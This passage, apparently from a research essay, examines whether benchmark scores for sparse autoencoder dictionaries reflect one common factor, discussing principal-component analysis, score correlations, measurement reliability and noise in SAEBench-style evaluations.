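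*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the first component explains 95% of the variance in a table of cybersecurity tasks and ten models, and that it was the only component supported by a comparison with 500 random tables. But the analysis seems to treat the models as the columns. A dominant component would then mean that all the models do poorly on the same tasks, not that the tasks all measure one ability. To test whether several dictionary scores measure the same thing, the scores have to be the columns.

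The choice of candidates also affects the answer. *BenchScope* (2026) found that only the first two components of a coding benchmark stayed the same across different subsets of models. Chanin's correlations between SAE scores suggest that results for dictionaries would be just as sensitive to which ones are compared. If eight scores all correlated at 0.44, his average for very different SAEs, the first component would explain about 51% of the variation. At 0.08, his average for similar ones, it would explain 20%, close to the 12.5% expected from unrelated scores. A total might therefore be a fair summary when comparing very different dictionaries, but mostly reflect a judgement about which scores matter when comparing close variants. This is only a rough guide, since each average comes from four dictionaries.

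Nobody seems to have published a factor analysis of dictionary scores, although Karvonen and colleagues have released results for more than 200 SAEs. The closest work is *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which tested measures of single concepts, including SAE latents. Li and colleagues treated readability (whether people can understand a concept) and faithfulness (whether it reflects what the model does) as separate properties from the start. They first checked reliability, using the common rule that a measure should correlate at 0.9 or more with itself when repeated. Four measures failed the reliability checks, including a version of automated explanation. Chanin found low noise in SAEBench's version, but the two results are compatible because SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents, while Li and colleagues scored concepts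 one at a time.

Noise in the scores also makes it hard to tell whether they measure different things. If two scores measure exactly the same thing, but only 50% of the variation in one and 80% in the other is real, their correlation will be about $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8}$, or 0.63. A factor analysis of SAEBench would therefore need repeated training runs to tell noise from real disagreement.

Finding one strong factor wouldn't prove that it measures interpretability. For example, a factor that depended mostly on explanation and probing scores would not detect a shuffled decoder. Adding steering results and human judgements as columns would reduce the chance of finding a strong factor that measures something else.
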